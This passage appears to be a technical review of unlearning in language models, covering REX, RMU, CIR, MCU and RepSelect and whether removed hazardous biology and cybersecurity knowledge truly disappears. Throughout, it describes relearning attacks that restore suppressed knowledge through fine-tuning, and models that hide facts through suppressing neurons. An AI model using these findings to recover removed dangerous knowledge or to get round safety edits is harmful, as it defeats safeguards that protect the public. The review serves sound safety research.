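*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method meant to avoid training from scratch. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide an MLP layer into many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the original ones. The developer then deletes the new experts.

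Deleting the new experts leaves much of the knowledge in the rest of the model. In Intern-S2, deleting them lowered accuracy on WMDP biology only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the rest of the model, which lowered accuracy to 29.6%. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the full procedure cut WMDP accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%, while the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of biology and health questions. Putting the deleted experts back afterwards raised WMDP accuracy to 80.8%, so they do hold much of the knowledge needed to answer the questions.

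After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, accuracy rose to 42.8% with REX, compared with 78.3% with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts attached and removed them afterwards, so the result shows that a developer can continue training before release without restoring most of the knowledge to the public version. An outsider would have only the version without those experts, so any hazardous knowledge relearned in fine-tuning would stay in the model.

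## Whether the knowledge is gone or can be recovered

An edited model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain it but fail to produce it. Researchers make three claims about unlearning, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer says it | Questions in several wordings and formats | Knowledge that only other prompts bring out |
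| The model no longer holds it | Probes of the inner layers | Knowledge in a form that the probe cannot read |
| The model cannot quickly regain it | Relearning tests | Knowledge that the retraining does not happen to uncover |

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the second claim an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

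I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had dated from 1949 and the training data had reflected this, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers look for signs that the condition fails. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the fact from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but failure is only weak evidence that the information is gone. According to Deeb and Roger, probes find almost nothing in models edited with RMU, yet people have still extracted the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

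Another approach is to compare a model's inner workings before and after the edit. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes two models with the same accuracy on the forget set. In one, unlearning has dismantled the connections that produce the answer, while in the other they are intact and a later layer redirects their output to a refusal. The paper's measure of change in these connections is 0 if they are unchanged and about 1 if they are dismantled. It was 1.14 for hazardous biology, but 0.74 for a control with randomly chosen connections, so a high value doesn't prove that an edit changed the right ones.

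Relearning tests can also mislead, because a badly damaged model may be slow to relearn even what it still contains, so the results mean little without a check that the model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models edited with RMU regained an average of 27 percentage points on hazardous questions after retraining, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses changes in the internal vectors to distinguish reversible suppression from collapse.

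### Other wordings and inner layers

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Huazheng Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared 15 unlearning methods on a wider range of questions than usual. They argue that a model made to forget who Prince Charles's son is should also fail when a question uses the prince's full name, asks who Prince William's father is, or asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. They found that unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers and retained the facts in their intermediate layers.

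The 2025 version of *Erasing Without Remembering*, which covers 13 methods, suggests that part of the problem is simpler. One test aimed to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of a set of questions about invented authors. The table shows the average per-token probability of the right answer. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO (direct preference optimisation) that needs only the unwanted answers.

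| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these authors | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
| DPO | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| PERMU | 39.2% | 30.1% |

The models assigned the right answers lower probability when the questions were rephrased. Unlearning had barely weakened the original answers, so it had not suppressed one wording while leaving the rest intact. The researchers had tuned each method to preserve a similar level of general ability, which probably made the unlearning mild. Their own method, PERMU, adds noise to obscure the name in a question, then trains the model towards the kind of answers it produces as a result.

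The researchers ranked the possible next tokens at every layer of the models. After gradient ascent, the right answer rose sharply in the ranking in the middle layers. It stayed near the top in the final layers, so the answer was not very well hidden there either. The 2025 version focuses on methods that train the model and omits those that locate and edit neurons, because these need facts in the form of triples. LAW, which does use triples, held up well against rephrased questions.

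### Neurons that learn to suppress an answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Nakyeong Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that had stopped giving the right answers. They scored each neuron, including units in the attention layers, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation, much like a one-step version of DEPN's score. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores work against it.

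A model can stop giving an answer because the neurons that support it have weakened, or because other neurons have learned to suppress it. In the second case, any later training that disturbs the suppressing neurons can bring the answer back.

Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, neurons' negative influence on the answers grew more than their positive influence shrank, so the models had mainly learned to suppress them. The suppressing neurons were mostly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, where Kwon and colleagues also found some of the largest traces of knowledge.

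A second test supports this interpretation. The researchers converted the internal vectors at each layer into token probabilities and compared the right answer with a random wrong one. If a model has lost a fact, the right answer should have the higher probability half the time. After gradient difference, it did so only about 20% of the time at some later layers. The fact can still be inferred from those layers, because picking the less probable answer would be right about 80% of the time.

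The team then retrained the models, either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and tested them on the other forgotten facts. Accuracy on these had been 0% before retraining.

| Method | After retraining on forgotten facts | After retraining on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% |
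| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's remedy, SSIUU, extends gradient difference with a penalty that keeps negative scores at their earlier level, so training has to lower the positive scores instead.

Some of these recoveries look larger than they are because they start from 0%, as the researchers tested only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Each question had three possible answers, so if retraining merely changed the model's guesses, up to a third of its answers could become right. The first three figures after retraining on forgotten facts are clearly above this level, but none of those for ordinary instructions are. But in Qwen2.5, ordinary instructions raised accuracy after gradient ascent to 63.6%, which guessing cannot explain.

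Zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution and cannot create this kind of suppression, so DEPN avoids one way of hiding knowledge. In their experiments, however, Hakimi and colleagues rewrote a neuron's output vector to make a word less likely, deliberately creating the suppression that Yang and colleagues warn against.

### Retraining after pruning

A model can still use its other neurons after some are removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

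The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, most responsive half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, most responsive half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
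| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of the skill after pruning and regained nearly all of it in two epochs of retraining. The concept of place names also moved between layers. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons in DistilBERT's last layer responded strongly to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, only 9% of that layer's remaining neurons did, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift from its last layer to the one before. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly over the layers.

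The neurons that took over had often responded to related concepts before. One neuron in DistilBERT was originally most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight they included "Malaysian" along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so it now responded to both the old concept and the new one. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

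The choice of neurons mattered less than the results for DistilBERT suggest. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did far more damage than removing the half that responded most to place names, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those neurons were the most important.

The study also provides no evidence that the pruned models still held the concept. They were retrained on about 15,000 labelled sentences, many of them with place names, so the retraining taught the task again. The original models had needed only three epochs to learn it, and the pruned models recovered in two, which is not much faster. The experiment shows that models can relearn the concept after ablation, but a model that had lost every trace of it could have done the same.

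### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can tell recovery from reteaching. They divide the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing all the others would not help anyone guess the one that is missing. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T and test it on V. If accuracy on V rises, the retraining cannot have supplied the answers, so the weights must still have contained them. They report

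recovery rate = accuracy on V after unlearning and retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. Three sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and deduplicated questions from WMDP. T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. The comparison included only edits that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Retraining still brought back many of the forgotten years even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

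The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model got 60% of four-option questions right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would still have regained about 79% of its advantage over guessing.

The fourth set was random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Here the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the two other methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Many of the tests described earlier used invented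 authors whom the model had learned about in fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

They argue for judging unlearning by whether the information is gone, because the alternatives are weaker tests. A developer can't try every prompt that might bring out dangerous knowledge, so a model that withholds it on known prompts may still reveal it on new ones. The speed of relearning is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many training steps would show that knowledge was removed rather than hidden. If the information is absent, no prompt can extract it. They accept that this standard may be stricter than safety requires, since making the information sufficiently hard to reach could be enough.

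Retraining on T might fail to uncover hidden knowledge if the model hides different facts in different ways. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while training it to keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T restored accuracy on V to 83%.

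The test can expose hidden knowledge but cannot prove that knowledge is gone. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent parts. Researchers have restored supposedly unlearned content in several other ways, some of which need no access to the weights.

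### CIR: removing what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang propose that retraining works so well because most unlearning damages general knowledge that the target shares with harmless text. If the target is the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, unlearning may damage the meaning of "capital". An attacker's texts contain the same general knowledge, so training on them repairs it, and the forgotten facts return.

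Their evidence includes the cosine similarity between the weight updates that unlearn different facts in Llama-3.2-1B. This predicts how much unlearning one fact will disrupt another, but doesn't measure lost answers. The updates for Paris and Madrid, as the capitals of France and Spain, had a similarity of 84%, compared with around 10% for unrelated facts, such as that diamond contains carbon. The same fact about Paris scored only 54% in German and 16% in Russian, so by this measure, unlearning it in English would disrupt the fact about Madrid more than the same fact in either language.

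CIR tries to restrict the update to what is specific to each fact. When a model trains on a token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors:

ΔW = −(learning rate) · g aᵀ

Here a is the activation vector that enters the matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The update changes the output for another input b in proportion to the dot product a·b.

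Suppose activations have three coordinates, for "capital city", France and Spain. The Paris sentence gives a = (3,1,0) and the Madrid sentence gives b = (3,0,1). An update computed from a affects Paris in proportion to a·a = 10 and Madrid in proportion to a·b = 9. If we first remove the shared coordinate, the update uses a′ = (0,1,0). It then no longer harms Madrid (a′·b = 0), but its effect on Paris is ten times weaker (a′·a = 1), so the update has to be larger or more frequent.

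Nobody has to say which directions are shared. Sondej and Yang assume that directions common to many forget texts are not specific to any one fact. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the forget texts and record a and g for every trained MLP matrix.
2. Calculate the average of the activations and their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Do the same for the gradients.
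3. Remove from each activation its component along the average and along the top 24 principal components. Remove the average and the top 36 from each gradient.
4. Multiply the remaining vectors to get the update, and apply it.
5. Recalculate the directions after each pass through the texts, because they drift.

Anywhere from 12 to 48 components worked about equally well. CIR does almost the reverse of ProFS, which finds what toxic examples have in common and projects it out of the weights. CIR finds what the forget texts have in common and projects it out of the update, so that it stays in the model.

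CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang got the best results with one that they call MLP breaking:

loss = max(0, y·y₀) / average of ‖y₀‖²

Here y is the MLP layer's current output and y₀ is its original output for the same token. The loss falls until the two are perpendicular. It builds on an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, which uses cosine similarity instead and applies it to the residual stream. A model can reduce cosine similarity without removing anything. If the original output is (1,0), adding (0,10) lowers the similarity from 1 to about 0.1, but the original component is still there. The dot product stays at 1, so this change does not lower the new loss.

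### The 0.1% threshold and the results after retraining

Sondej and Yang divided unlearning runs at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Unlearning before that point survived retraining. Unlearning after it was usually reversible, though some of it partly survived. This may partly explain Deeb and Roger's results, because they allowed a 5% drop in accuracy on retained material. It also means that avoiding damage to retained knowledge is better than repairing it afterwards by training on a retain set.

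The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions, following Deeb and Roger in retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, Circuit Breakers and gradient difference each lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the researchers allowed those two methods a 3% rise. Even then, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the better of the two, on biology questions and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions.

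These multiples are unstable because the baseline's reduction is close to zero. A 24-point reduction is 80 times a 0.3-point one but only 30 times a 0.8-point one. The abstract of Sondej and Yang's workshop version gives 30 and 6 instead of 80 and 30. The accuracies are more informative. In a search for the best layers, with no retain set and a limit of 0.5%, accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with CIR and MLP breaking. At the 0.1% limit, CIR without a retain set left accuracy at 41% on cybersecurity and 51% on biology, so training on retained text still helped.

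Another team has since tested CIR. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same model and the same kind of retraining:

| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Retrained | Biology: unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
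| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

All the methods looked successful before retraining. Afterwards, RMU and MLP breaking had lost most of their effect, while CIR kept biology accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gap was larger on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the recovery there came from questions that are easy to guess, since the longest option was correct for 52% of the questions on which retraining helped. CIR also hardly affected general knowledge. The model scored about 65% on MMLU after CIR, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 53% or less after RMU.

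### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao and colleagues examined which changes retraining reverses. They measured how far the internal vectors moved along each principal component during unlearning and how far they moved back during retraining. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, along which the vectors vary most, and retraining often reversed over 90% of these changes. Changes along minor components survived better. A simplified mathematical model gives

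share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

where σ² is the variance along the component, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one component, it reverses only about 21% along a component with a tenth of the variance.

Their method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes the dominant components before calculating the loss, whereas CIR removes them from the update. The two work best together. When they removed the same number of random directions as a control, accuracy after retraining was about the same as with CIR alone (37.6% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology). So the benefit depends on which directions the method removes.

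Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RepSelect*. Within the directions they analysed, 34% of the weight change from retraining was in the 50 most dominant ones. The share was 33–41% for the four common unlearning methods included in this analysis, but only about 6% for RepSelect, the successor to CIR. RepSelect damps dominant directions in proportion to their size instead of removing them, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest one selected keeps a tenth of its component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of hazardous biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning with RepSelect and at most 0.033 after retraining.

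### Tendencies are harder than facts

Sondej and Yang doubted that CIR would work for tendencies such as deceptiveness. Its central assumption is that directions common to the forget texts are irrelevant, which makes sense if each text contains a different fact. But if all the texts show the same tendency, that tendency is probably among their common directions, and CIR would protect it. The same problem could occur if all the forget texts are about one person.

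*RepSelect* includes two such targets, abusive answers about animals and flattery of the user. Because a model normally suppresses abusive answers, the method first trains a temporary add-on that brings them out, then calculates the update with the add-on in place. For animal abuse in Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the harmful answers was 0.128 after unlearning and rose to 0.178 after retraining. The lasting reduction was only about 13% compared with a model without unlearning.

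Sondej and colleagues point out that a per-token reduction in probability compounds over a long answer. If every token is 13% less likely, a 50-token answer keeps 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. But this applies to one exact answer, and the probability of getting any abusive answer could fall much less because there are many ways to write one. Unlearning does have a lasting effect on tendencies, but so far it is much weaker than the effect on facts.

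### Relearning tests of DEPN, ProFS and LAW

No one appears to have published a relearning test of DEPN, ProFS or LAW. Sondej and Yang cite all three but did not retrain models edited with them. They write that all existing unlearning is easy to reverse, and their evidence on ablation is the study by Lo and colleagues, which retrained models on the pruned concept. The closest direct evidence is from LACUNA, where many email addresses came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit, a method related to LAW.

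The account of dominant and minor directions suggests that LAW's edits might be more durable because they change the weights mainly along directions that ordinary text rarely uses, although LAW starts from an update that trains the model to give a different answer. The account also suggests that retraining might quickly restore the few directions ProFS removes from each layer if they are also dominant in the attacker's text. DEPN leaves phone numbers with considerable exposure even before retraining, so there is plenty left to recover.

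DEPN would be the easiest of the three to test properly. Phone numbers are nearly independent facts, so researchers could remove a set of them, retrain the model on half and measure the exposure of the other half. Toxicity can't be split this way, because any toxic text used for retraining would also teach the model to be toxic. A fair test of ProFS would have to compare how quickly the edited model and a model trained only on harmless text become toxic when retrained on toxic text.
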